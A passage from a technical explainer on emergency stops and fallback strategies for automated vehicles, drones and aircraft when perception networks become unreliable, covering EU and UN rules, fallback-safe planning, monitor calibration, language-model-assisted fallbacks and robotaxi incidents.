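The closest measurement again comes from Gottschalk and colleagues. They sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were, measured by the entropy of the softmax values, which is high when a network spreads its confidence over many classes. Among the EMNIST letters that the networks were most certain about, the correlation was 1.0 even with separate training images, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other was too. Wrong labels in the test set could explain some of these shared errors. In the most uncertain group, the correlation for networks that differed in all three respects was only 0.27.

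A monitor based on uncertainty would flag the most uncertain group, where the correlation is lower. But errors are also much more common there, so p is no longer small. If half of all errors fell into this group, each network would be wrong on about 41% of the group's images. The second network would then be wrong on about 57% of the images that the first got wrong, despite the low correlation. The confident group is worse in a different way, because the monitor would not flag it and the second branch would not have helped anyway.

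The nuScenes figures are also an approximation, because they measure how often the lidar misses an object that the camera has missed, not how often the lidar is wrong when a monitor has flagged the camera. No published study seems to have measured how often a second road sensor is wrong when a monitor has flagged the first.

Developers could measure how often the second branch fails on flagged frames by labelling those frames in their own recordings and counting its errors. This takes far less driving than proving overall safety, because flags are much more common than fatal failures. However, false alarms can make the result misleading. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example raises 90 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, and the second branch is wrong on 45 of the correctly flagged frames and 5 of the others. It is then wrong on only about 1% of all flagged frames, but on half of those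 where the car needed it. Developers should therefore report the two groups separately. With this monitor, a sample of 300 flagged frames would contain only about five correct flags, and collecting 300 correct flags would take about 17,000 flagged frames. Successive frames from one bank of fog would also count as little more than one observation.

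## What does an emergency mode do, and when is stopping safe?

If no branch is fit to use for driving, the arbiter triggers the emergency mode. For fully automated vehicles in the EU, the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 specifies most of what happens next. It calls the stop a "minimal risk manoeuvre" and reserves "emergency operation" for quick reactions to danger, such as swerving around lost cargo.

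### From the trigger to the restart

Under the regulation, a vehicle has to start the manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of its operational design domain (ODD) or when a failure prevents it from driving. It also has to try to perform the manoeuvre after an accident. Passengers must be able to request the manoeuvre, and an on-board or remote operator, if there is one, may also request it.

This list does not include a monitor's flag. Suppose the manufacturer includes fog in the ODD, but the camera network is unreliable in it. The car is still inside its ODD, and nothing has failed under the regulation, which defines a failure as the result of a fault. Other provisions do cover this case. The system has to evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. The definition of operational safety also includes missed detections and disturbances such as fog, and it explicitly concerns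 cases without a system fault. The manufacturer therefore has to address the risk, and one way is to make the flag a trigger in its own safety concept.

An emergency mode also needs a rule for how long a problem must last before the car stops. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the rules on the manoeuvre unchanged but addressed this question for automated valet parking. A parking car may continue if it only appears to leave its ODD, for example because its estimated position is briefly inaccurate, and then confirms that it is still inside. Such cars may not exceed 30 km/h, so they travel at most about 8 metres during a one-second wait, much less than a car would on a motorway.

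Once the system decides to stop, it must signal this to its passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights. It then brakes to a standstill "in the safest possible place", aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder if the vehicle or its driving system has a severe failure. The table compares the limit with 8 m/s², which is close to full braking on a dry road.

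| Speed | Stop at 4 m/s² | Stop at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m, 2.1 s | 4 m, 1.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 24 m, 3.5 s | 12 m, 1.7 s |
| 100 km/h | 96 m, 6.9 s | 48 m, 3.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 163 m, 9.0 s | 82 m, 4.5 s |

Gentle braking gives the drivers behind more time to react, and it matters even more for people standing in a shuttle bus. Where no specific traffic rules apply, the regulation limits the horizontal acceleration of such vehicles to 2.4 m/s² in ordinary driving but allows more in an emergency. Braking at 2.4 m/s², a shuttle would need 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

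At the end of the manoeuvre, the vehicle should be stationary with its parking brake on, according to a summary of draft UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The passengers may then want to get out. The EU regulation requires automatic doors to unlock in an emergency when it is safe to do so, but a car whose camera perception has just become unreliable may be unable to detect whether a lorry is about to pass the door.

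The vehicle may drive off again only after an operator or its self-checks confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. A self-check that looks only for faults would pass immediately in fog, because nothing is broken, so the check has to include the monitor. A monitor that averages over many images gets little new information while the car is parked, because the images all show the same stretch of road.

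A draft of the new global rules was stricter about restarting after a collision, requiring the vehicle to remain stationary unless a road safety agent directed otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected that this seems to assume an agent will be nearby. If help took half an hour to arrive, the car would block the road for that long.

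### Where to stop

The UN rules specify when a vehicle must stop, but not how or where. The draft guidance gives four examples: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking space. In *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, the choice depends on the ODD and the reason for stopping. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

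| Manoeuvre | Main danger | What the vehicle still has to perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Braking in lane | A following vehicle runs into it | Its lane and any obstacle ahead, for a few seconds |
| Pulling over | It hits a vehicle in the next lane, or something on the shoulder | Also the traffic beside and behind it, and free space at the roadside |
| Driving on to a chosen place | All the dangers of normal driving | Nearly everything, including junctions and traffic lights |

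Braking in lane requires the least perception, but in fog it can leave a stationary car where other drivers don't expect one. If visibility is 50 metres, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time only from 73 km/h or less. From 80 km/h, the impact speed would be about 37 km/h, and from 100 km/h about 77 km/h. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because hazard lights are visible from further away than an unlit car, but many drivers take longer than a second to react.

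Pulling over gets the car out of its lane, but the car has to detect traffic coming from behind. Suppose it has slowed to 60 km/h and needs five seconds to cross into the next lane, where a van is approaching at 130 km/h. The van gains 97 metres in that time, so the car would have to detect it from at least that far away, unless it relied on the van's driver to brake. A rear radar could probably do this in fog, but a rear camera could not.

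Driving on to a car park two kilometres away takes two minutes at 60 km/h, while stopping in lane from 100 km/h takes seven seconds. For those two minutes the car needs a perception path good enough for normal traffic, even if only at lower speed. It therefore needs a redundancy branch, because the emergency mode only changes the destination.

The best place to stop therefore depends on how much of the car's perception still works and on the traffic. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, stopping in the lane mostly annoys other drivers. On a motorway, a car with a working rear radar has good reason to try to reach the shoulder, but a car that cannot detect anything beside it may be safer staying in its lane, where drivers behind can at least predict its path.

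Regulators may not find out how often vehicles stop in unsafe places. In a comment on the draft UN reporting rules, SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that manufacturers must report a vehicle's failure to reach the stopped state, but not a stop in an unsafe location, a term the regulation doesn't define. A stop on a level crossing would therefore count as a success. The record of robotaxis on public roads gives a better idea of how often this matters.

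### Braking with almost no perception

All three manoeuvres require some working perception. Without it, the car can brake while either holding the steering straight or following a path it stored earlier.

ISO 23793-1, the 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, covers a "straight stop" and an "in-lane stop". A straight stop is simple and works on a straight road. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a 1.8-metre-wide car that drives straight on is 0.85 metres off its line after 29 metres, which puts it at the edge of a 3.5-metre lane. By the time it has stopped from 100 km/h, it is more than nine metres off its line and has probably left the road.

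A stored path solves this problem if the planner updates it throughout the trip, as in the Safe Halt design. When the flag comes, the car follows the latest stored path, using wheel-speed sensors to measure distance and a gyroscope to measure how far it has turned, so it doesn't need a camera or lane markings. Small errors accumulate but stay tolerable over such a short distance. The starting direction still has to be accurate, because an error of half a degree would move the car sideways by about 0.8 metres over 96 metres, which is most of the margin in the lane.

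A path planned from unreliable perception is itself unreliable. The monitor by Sämann and Gross averages over ten seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 278 metres. If perception became unreliable at the start of those ten seconds, the last trustworthy path would need to be 374 metres long to cover both that distance and the stop. A planner that looks eight seconds ahead covers only 222 metres, so by the time the monitor flagged the problem, the car would have driven past the end of every path it planned with good perception, and all newer paths would be suspect. A stored map could provide the shape of the lane for the whole route if the car knows its position.

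Maps don't show pedestrians, though. A stop from 50 km/h takes 3.5 seconds, and someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost five metres in that time. That is enough to step off the pavement and reach the middle of the lane, where the car would hit them even if it braked as planned.

An obstacle already on the road is just as dangerous if fog hid it. Suppose a car starts braking from 100 km/h with a broken-down lorry 60 metres ahead. At 4 m/s², the car hits the lorry at about 61 km/h. At 8 m/s², it stops 12 metres short. Harder braking reduces the risk of hitting an undetected obstacle but increases the risk of being hit from behind, and a car without working perception can't determine which risk is greater.

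For this reason, Safe Halt also has a separate perception system to check the path for obstacles. Stopping with any protection against collisions still requires a working sensor.

### Asking a driver to take over

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, sets no performance requirements. For Level 3, it defines a "fallback-ready user", who has to take over on request but may look away from the road until then.

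UN Regulation 157 puts the Level 3 arrangement into law for automated lane keeping, which it has allowed at up to 130 km/h since 2023. The system issues a "transition demand" and must intensify it within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the demand began. The car then slows down in its lane, with a target deceleration of at most 4 m/s², as in the EU regulation. If the system can't detect the lane markings, the car must follow an "appropriate trajectory" instead.

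Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control, but not for all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control without time pressure. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that people respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they are holding a phone or another device.

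Drivers also need time to understand the traffic after they take hold of the wheel. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five or seven seconds to take over before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner, but their decisions were generally worse. A driver who responds after three seconds in dense fog may well need several more to work out where the lane goes.

The car must keep driving itself while it waits for the driver to take over. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in ten seconds, more than twice the distance it would need to stop at 4 m/s². A takeover request therefore places greater demands on perception than an in-lane stop does. It works well if the car can anticipate the end of its ODD or has a redundancy branch that lasts for ten seconds, but it is a poor response to a flag that leaves the car with no reliable perception. Regulation 157 therefore lets the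 system start the stopping manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, although a flag alone may not count as such a failure.

It is still unsettled whether a car with a person to fall back on should have to meet a different standard when it stops itself than a car without one. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) asked for a correction to draft UN guidance that implied a lower standard for one of the two kinds of system. It says that after leaving the ODD, both must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from the same month, recommends leaving out an explanation of how the two differ, because the UN's expert group had not fully explored the question.

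### Help from a remote operator

A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, but it can contact a person at a control centre. Under the EU regulation, this "remote intervention operator" may ask the car to start a minimal risk manoeuvre, change its route or stopping points, and confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes while it is standing still. The operator may not drive the car, and the automated system must keep performing the driving task throughout.

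The car may ask for confirmation only at a standstill, so remote help mostly comes after the stop and can't replace it. This makes sense because an operator who has been watching another vehicle needs several seconds to understand the scene, just as a driver does, and the radio link may fail in the meantime.

Remote assistance is most useful when the image is clear but the network has no class for the object. A person can see at a glance that the object ahead is an empty plastic bag. Remote assistance helps less in fog because the operator sees the road through the same cameras, though a radar display might help a little.

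After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the regulation also lets the operator help clear the road by asking the car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever capability it has left. At that speed it covers 100 metres a minute and can brake to a halt in about 35 centimetres, so a short-range sensor is enough. A person at the scene can instead steer the car by remote control at the same speed, without relying on its cameras, as long as they stay within ten metres and have the car in direct view.

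### The new UN rules and the ISO standards

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, which have different legal effects. One is the Global Technical Regulation, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies as No. 26. It has no effect on the road by itself. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each participating country, including the United States, is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and may conclude that it can't.

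The other is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, and late amendments changed its fallback requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the participating countries on 30 July 2026. It will become binding six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027 as the starting date.

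The new texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of the older "minimal risk condition". The change seems sensible, since stopping in a motorway lane reduces the risk but hardly minimises it. The braking threshold seems likely to stay the same. A proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaces the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table and confirms the threshold of 4 m/s² in that table.

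The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, supported adopting the draft but criticised how it measures safety. It argued that "a competent and careful human driver" is not an objective benchmark, and that an outright ban on causing collisions ignores stopping distances and obscured sensors. The second objection applies to an emergency stop in fog, where a car may work as designed and still hit something. But if the rules required nothing in that situation, a manufacturer would have little reason to make the car slow down before the fog got thick.

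Two ISO documents cover perception that is inadequate even though nothing has broken. Under ISO 21448, developers look for the "triggering conditions", such as fog or low sun, under which a limitation of the system leads to a hazard, and reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. They can do this by improving the perception, restricting the ODD, or adding a fallback. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the idea to "output insufficiencies" of machine learning components, such as a flagged camera network, and also covers systematic errors and random hardware errors. Neither document is a law, and both leave the choice between a stop and a second branch to the developer.

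### Applications with and without a safe state nearby

An emergency mode is only as good as the state it leads to, and that differs greatly between machines.

| Application | Nearest safe state | What it needs to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Standing still and holding its load | Brakes on its joints |
| Train | Stopped on the track | Brakes, and signals that hold back other trains |
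| Taxiing aircraft | Stopped on the taxiway | Brakes, and a controller who knows about it |
| Car on a motorway | On the shoulder or off the motorway | A view of the lane and the traffic around it |
| Drone | On the ground | Height, position and a clear place to land |
| Aircraft on approach | None nearby, so it climbs away | Instruments for attitude, speed and height, then another way to land |

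A factory robot comes closest to the ideal, because its designers control the surroundings. A fence or a light curtain can keep people out, and an unnecessary stop loses only production time, so far more false alarms are acceptable than in a car. Even here, cutting the power is not always safe. An arm without brakes would drop whatever it was holding, which is why many robots first come to a controlled stop and then switch off.

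A train can stop without perceiving anything, and stopping is nearly always safe. The exception is a fire in a long tunnel, where it is usually better to leave the tunnel before stopping. The safe state therefore depends on the kind of emergency, as it does for a car on a level crossing.

A drone with several rotors can hover while it waits for a sensor to recover, although it must land before its battery runs out, and a fixed-wing drone can't hover. If the camera that normally finds a landing site has failed, a drone can descend using satellite position and a height sensor, but it might land on somebody. Operators can reduce this risk by choosing landing sites in advance, much as a car can store a path. However, a site that was empty at takeoff may be occupied by the time the drone lands, and the descent alone takes half a minute from 60 metres at 2 m/s.

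An aircraft on approach has the least time to respond and cannot stop. Suppose a neural network guides it to the runway by camera and the monitor raises a flag at a height of 60 metres. At 70 m/s on a normal three-degree descent, the aircraft would reach the ground in about 16 seconds. It goes around, meaning it applies power, climbs away and either tries again or flies to another airport. It can do this without seeing the runway, because it needs only its instruments and knowledge of the terrain and obstacles around the airport. If the network failed at 60 metres and the monitor took ten seconds to raise the flag, the aircraft would have only about six seconds left to begin climbing.

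A go-around keeps the aircraft safe only while its fuel lasts. Before the fuel runs out, the aircraft needs a way to land that doesn't depend on the flagged network, such as a radio landing system or a pilot.

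## How can a system keep a safe stop within reach?

A delivery drone has to prepare a safe stop while its camera network still works. If the network fails above a field, the drone can land, but above a busy road, landing would put it in front of traffic. Hovering helps only for a short time, because a drone without a position estimate drifts with the wind. The drone could keep flying without the network and land beyond the road, but only if the far side is close enough and the last good position estimate is recent.

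In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) describe a controller that carries out a step only if the vehicle could still reach safety afterwards without its perception network. Drivers learn a similar rule for level crossings, where they must not drive onto the tracks until there is room on the other side. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again with new measurements.

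### What the controller needs in advance

No network estimates a vehicle's position perfectly, so developers must decide how much error the controller should tolerate. If x is the vehicle's true state, such as its position, direction and speed, and x̂ is the estimate, the error is e = x − x̂. The perception error bound is a set E of acceptable errors, and perception has failed once e lies outside it. A larger E means the vehicle has to keep a wider margin from every hazard, even on a clear day, while a smaller E lets it go closer but makes it abandon more trips.

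The fallback measurement y = g(x) contains only the parts of the state that other sensors still measure after the network fails. The method assumes that y stays accurate. For example, an aircraft's wheel sensors measure its speed but not its distance from the centre of the runway.

Formally, a set of safe states X_R is a recovery set if some rule π_R, which chooses the control input from y alone, satisfies

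f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for all x ∈ X_R and all w ∈ W

Here f gives the state one step later, and W contains every disturbance the developers allow for, such as a gust of wind. A vehicle that enters the set can therefore stay in it without the failed network. For a drone, standing still on the ground beside the road is such a set, with the rule "keep the motors off". A recovery set can also be in the air. For a drone that aborts a landing, Sinha and colleagues use all states at least 2 metres up, from which the drone can keep climbing.

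### A normal plan and a blind plan

At every step, the controller does the following:

1. It takes the network's estimate and checks whether the monitor has raised an alarm.
2. If there is no alarm, it computes a normal plan towards the destination and a fallback plan that uses only y.
3. It calculates every state that the vehicle could reach under the fallback plan, given any error in E and any disturbance in W. All these states must be safe, and the plan must end in the recovery set.
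4. Both plans must begin with the same control input. The vehicle carries out this input, and the controller starts again.
5. If there is an alarm, the vehicle follows the rest of the previous fallback plan and then the recovery rule.

When the alarm comes, the newest estimate may be wrong, so the controller cannot use it to compute a new plan. Because the first input is shared, the vehicle has just completed the first step of the previous fallback plan and can continue with the second. If there is no alarm, the rest of that plan, followed by the recovery rule, is still a valid fallback. The controller can therefore always find a fallback, provided that one existed at the start and that the monitor raises the alarm no later than the first error outside E.

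The fallback plan also restricts normal operation. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 6 metres of the runway's centre line. If it brakes evenly to a stop in five seconds, it covers 12.5 metres. A direction error of up to 7 degrees could carry it up to 1.5 metres sideways while it brakes, and its position estimate may already be wrong by 1.3 metres. When it taxis straight ahead, the controller therefore has to keep its estimated position within about 3.2 metres of the centre line.

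Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that crosses a road with a landing area on each side. The controller looked for a fallback plan to each area separately and used the one that scored better. The drone slowed down as it approached the road and kept the near area within reach until the controller found a path to the far one, then crossed. With a comparison controller that planned a landing only after the camera failed, the drone landed on the road.

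This simple simulation assumed a road only two metres wide, a drone moving in a vertical plane, and a controller that registered the failure immediately. Wind could push the drone sideways at about 0.33 m/s, or half a metre in 1.5 seconds. On a wide motorway, the drone would have to fly blind for longer, so the landing area would need a wider margin.

### Setting the alarm threshold from recorded failures

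A real monitor can miss a failure, so developers need to know how often it does. Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new score with scores from past cases. It works for any distribution of scores, as long as the new case comes from the same distribution as the past ones.

Successive frames of one run are too similar to count as independent cases, but one frame per run is enough because the controller only needs an alarm by the first failure. The developers record many runs along with the vehicle's true position, and in each run they find the first frame with an error outside E. The monitor's scores for these frames form the set A, and |A| is the number of recorded failures.

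In operation, a high score means that the image looks unusual. For each new score, the monitor calculates

q = (number of scores in A above the new score + 1) / (|A| + 1)

and raises an alarm if q ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is the share of failures that the developers are willing to miss. A random number settles ties.

With 39 recorded failures and δ = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm if at least two of the recorded scores are lower than the new one. A new failure's score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking. The monitor misses the failure only if its score is the lowest or second-lowest, which has probability 2/40, or 5%.

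The resulting guarantee for a whole run is

P(the vehicle stays safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1)

which gives 92.5% in this example. The last term allows for rounding, because δ rarely corresponds to a whole number of recorded failures.

The guarantee holds even if the monitor's score is a poor indicator of failure, but a poor indicator causes many false alarms. The reconstruction monitor by Sämann and Gross, for example, averages over ten seconds, so its score would still look almost normal at the moment of a sudden failure. To catch that failure, the threshold would have to be low enough to flag almost normal scores, and the vehicle would then stop on many ordinary trips.

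The percentage is also an average over the sets of failures the developers might have recorded. With 39 failures and δ = 5%, about one set in 20 would give a threshold that misses nearly 12% of failures or more.

To limit missed failures to one in a million, the developers would need about a million recorded failures. The risk per trip is lower than the risk per failure, because most trips have no failure. If one trip in 1,000 has a failure and the monitor misses 1% of failures, the vehicle is at risk on one trip in 100,000. Limiting misses to 1% takes about 100 recorded failures, but recording them in ordinary service would take about 100,000 trips. Hodge and colleagues point out that data for safety-critical systems can be too expensive or too dangerous to collect.

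### When conditions differ from the recordings

Developers could record failures faster by seeking out bad weather, but the failures would then have to resemble those in service. If they do not, the guarantee weakens to

P(the vehicle stays safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV

TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of failures in the recordings and the distribution in service. It is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose a fifth of the failures in service come from smoke, which the recordings don't include, and smoke gives lower scores than any in A. If the other failures match the recordings, TV is 0.2 and the guarantee drops from 92.5% to 72.5%. The developers would not notice the drop, because they cannot calculate TV without data from service.

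Changes in the vehicle can have the same effect. Hodge and colleagues mention sensor mountings that wear out and vibrate more. Changing the controller can also matter, because a vehicle that drives differently encounters different situations. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend recording the failures while Fallback-Safe MPC is in control. A supervisor with access to the true position triggers the fallback as soon as the error leaves E, which also keeps these runs safe.

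### The taxiing test

Sinha and colleagues tested the whole method in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with an aircraft taxiing along a runway at a target speed of 5 m/s. A small network estimated the aircraft's direction and its distance from the centre line. They trained it on 40,000 images from clear mornings, so rain, snow and darkness were outside its domain. In 20 runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

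The fallback was to brake to a stop, using measurements from the wheel sensors. A second network, trained on the same clear images, reconstructed each camera image, and the monitor used the reconstruction error as its score. Each run started in clear weather and had a one-in-three chance that conditions would then worsen over five seconds, with darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise of random severity.

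The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. Since only about 33 of the calibration runs would have had bad conditions, A probably contained 33 failures at most, and the method could not have guaranteed a risk below about 3%. The main results were:

- The share of missed failures stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting.
- With a limit of 5%, almost no run without a perception failure ended in a stop.
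- With a limit of 10%, the aircraft stayed on the runway in all the runs shown.
- In over 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped, it would otherwise have left the runway.

Fewer than one in five stops therefore turned out to be unnecessary. Not all of these were false alarms as defined for the second result, because an estimate can be off by more than 1.3 metres without the aircraft leaving the runway.

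The calibration used only 100 runs, compared with 40,000 images for training, so developers could plausibly repeat it for each new setting. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an aircraft trained on American runways that has to operate in Europe. But the calibration and test runs used the same mix of weather, so the experiment does not show how well the method works in conditions missing from the recordings.

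The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. Its guarantee covers only the first failure in each run, so it does not show that a later normal score means the network has recovered. A brief shadow could therefore leave the aircraft stopped on the runway until someone restarts it.

### Choosing a fallback with a language model

A landing can be dangerous even when the drone's position estimate is correct, for example if the landing pad is on fire. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system for such cases. AESOP uses a large language model to assess whether an unusual scene is dangerous and, if so, to choose among several prepared fallbacks.

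Large language models are too slow to check every image, so AESOP starts with a faster test. An object detector turns the image into a short text, and a small language model converts the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AESOP compares this vector with stored vectors from ordinary flights and raises an alarm if even the most similar ones differ too much. This takes about 0.05 seconds on a small onboard computer.

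After an alarm, the large model receives the description and reasons about the danger. This took GPT-3.5 Turbo 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 18.9 seconds. A drone flying at 2.5 m/s covers 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4, and by then it may no longer be able to reach the landing site the model selects.

AESOP's controller plans a path to each fallback site and makes all the paths identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the model may take to answer. The drone follows this shared part while it waits, usually slowing down, and the paths separate only after the answer arrives. If the model classifies the scene as harmless, the drone resumes its task. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered an alarm, and the drone landed as planned. When another drone occupied the landing site, it used an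 alternative site, and when both sites were occupied, it flew to a holding area.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site the model chose. A controller that planned a path only after the model's answer arrived succeeded in 15% of cases, and a version of Fallback-Safe MPC that also waited for the answer succeeded in 23%. The original Fallback-Safe MPC starts its fallback immediately, so the 23% figure does not measure its performance.

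The 100% result depends on two conditions. The simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, half of what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed in the hardware test, and planned only four seconds ahead. GPT-4's answer would have arrived long after the end of the plan. Success also meant reaching the chosen site, whether or not the choice was right. In a separate test with text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, the models had to decide whether an unusual scene required a fallback:

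| Model | Dangerous scenes recognised | Harmless scenes judged dangerous | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 10% | 90% |

Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The better one still dismissed about one in nine dangerous scenes and took six times as long as the other. These figures are out of date because newer models have replaced both, but any model that takes seconds to answer needs a similar arrangement.

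AESOP's guarantee also assumes that the drone's own position and speed remain known. If the position comes from the camera network and that network fails, AESOP's paths are no longer reliable, and the drone needs the error bound and blind plan of Fallback-Safe MPC.

### Finding landing sites before the alarm

AESOP chooses among sites that people have defined in advance, but defining them is difficult when a drone flies across a whole city. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which looks for sites during the flight. While everything is normal, FORTRESS gives a camera image to a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, and prompts it to point to places such as empty flat roofs. A depth sensor measures the distances to these places, and FORTRESS stores their positions.

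The system also asks a language model for a list of dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, a faster model compares descriptions of the surroundings with this list. For instance, a person on a ladder counts as a danger, but a ladder alone does not. A path planner then looks for a route to a stored site that stays 4 metres away from these dangers and 2 metres away from other obstacles. If it finds no route, it tries another site.

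By doing the slow work in advance, FORTRESS reduces the delay after the alarm:

| Task | When | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding landing sites | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| Listing possible dangers | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Checking a description for danger | After the alarm | 0.01 s |
| Planning the route | After the alarm | 1.3 s |

A drone flying at 10 m/s travels 13 metres while FORTRESS plans a fallback route. Unlike Fallback-Safe MPC, FORTRESS does not restrict normal flight to keep a safe site within reach, so its planner may find no safe route.

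In a simulated city, FORTRESS planned safe landings on roofs in more than 90% of cases. In the remaining cases, something unsafe occupied every roof. A planner adapted from AESOP avoided collisions but chose routes close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. Another comparison planner kept 4 metres away from every object and often found no route.

### Can the fallback's own network fail?

AESOP and FORTRESS respond to an unreliable situation by running more neural networks, which can also fail in fog if they rely on the same camera.

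The networks can also fail in clear weather. According to Ganai and colleagues, the vision-language model sometimes suggested landing sites close to people or cars. Their object detectors were also unreliable at long range, so the simulated drone had to check the scene again and replan as it approached. In tests with a four-legged robot on a building site, the best version of FORTRESS's danger check recognised 82% of dangerous scenes and 98% of safe ones. With a different language model for the comparison, it recognised only 51% of dangerous scenes and 82% of safe ones. The model that did best on the building site did worse than the others on descriptions of road traffic, so developers cannot assume that the best model for one application will suit another.

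AESOP's fast test has similar weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues tried it on simulated driving scenes with planted hazards, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The small model they used on the real drone missed 31% of the hazards, even with a perfect list of the objects in each scene. A larger model missed 5% but took about ten times as long. They also tried CLIP, a network that converts images directly into vectors. Its false alarm rate was 5% when the stored examples included the test routes without the hazards, but 57% when they came only from other routes, because ordinary streets missing from the examples were flagged as anomalies.

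One reason to use such models anyway is that they have learned from far more varied data than a drone's own camera network, so they may recognise a burning roof even if the drone's training images didn't include one. Another is that FORTRESS selects its landing sites before the alarm, when the images are more likely to be good. But if the monitor is slow to raise the alarm, FORTRESS could store sites that it found in bad images, as can happen with a car's stored path. Neither set of experiments measured the error rate that matters here, which is how often the fallback's networks are wrong when the primary network has failed. In the hardware test of FORTRESS, an external motion-capture system tracked the drone, so its position estimate stayed accurate throughout.

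Fallback-Safe MPC avoids this problem after the alarm because its blind plan uses no neural network, but someone has to define the recovery set beforehand. A drone over a city would also benefit from a separate downward-facing radar or thermal camera to detect people at the landing site, even if the drone could not navigate with that sensor.

A drone could also combine the methods. The controller would always keep one blind landing within reach, and a language model could suggest a better site if the images were good and the answer came in time. Sinha and colleagues leave open what a drone using AESOP should do if the answer comes too late, but the blind landing would be a natural default.

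## What happened when robotaxis stopped, or failed to?

Recall reports and company statements describe cases where a robotaxi's fallback caused harm or didn't start when it should have. None of them shows that an out-of-domain input was the cause. Companies rarely publish what their training data contained or whether a monitor raised a flag, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on the published accounts.

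| Event | What happened | Out-of-domain input? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | A car pulled over after a collision and dragged a pedestrian | Plausible |
| Waymo and Zoox test drives, 2024 and 2025 | Sudden stops injured test drivers | Plausible for some stops |
| Waymo, San Antonio, April 2026 | A car slowed for a flood but drove in | No, the car detected the water |
| Waymo, Phoenix and San Francisco Bay Area, April and May 2026 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | Plausible for some cars |
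| Zoox, Las Vegas, June 2026 | A car drove into a smoke-covered fire scene | Plausible, and the closest fit |
| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | Cars waited in traffic for remote staff | Plausible for single requests, but not the cause of the backlog |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026 | At least 100 cars stopped in the road | No sign of one |

### Stops that injured people

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the robotaxi moved right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian before stopping. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and set the car moving again to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres), according to Autoblog (2023).

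After a collision, Cruise's software could pull over or stay where it was. It chose based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed, so the choice depended on perception. Staying put would have been right in this case and would have required no perception. Cruise says the problem could occur when a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of the car. Training data probably contain few such scenes, so an out-of-domain input is a plausible cause, but a badly designed rule for classifying impacts could have had the same result.

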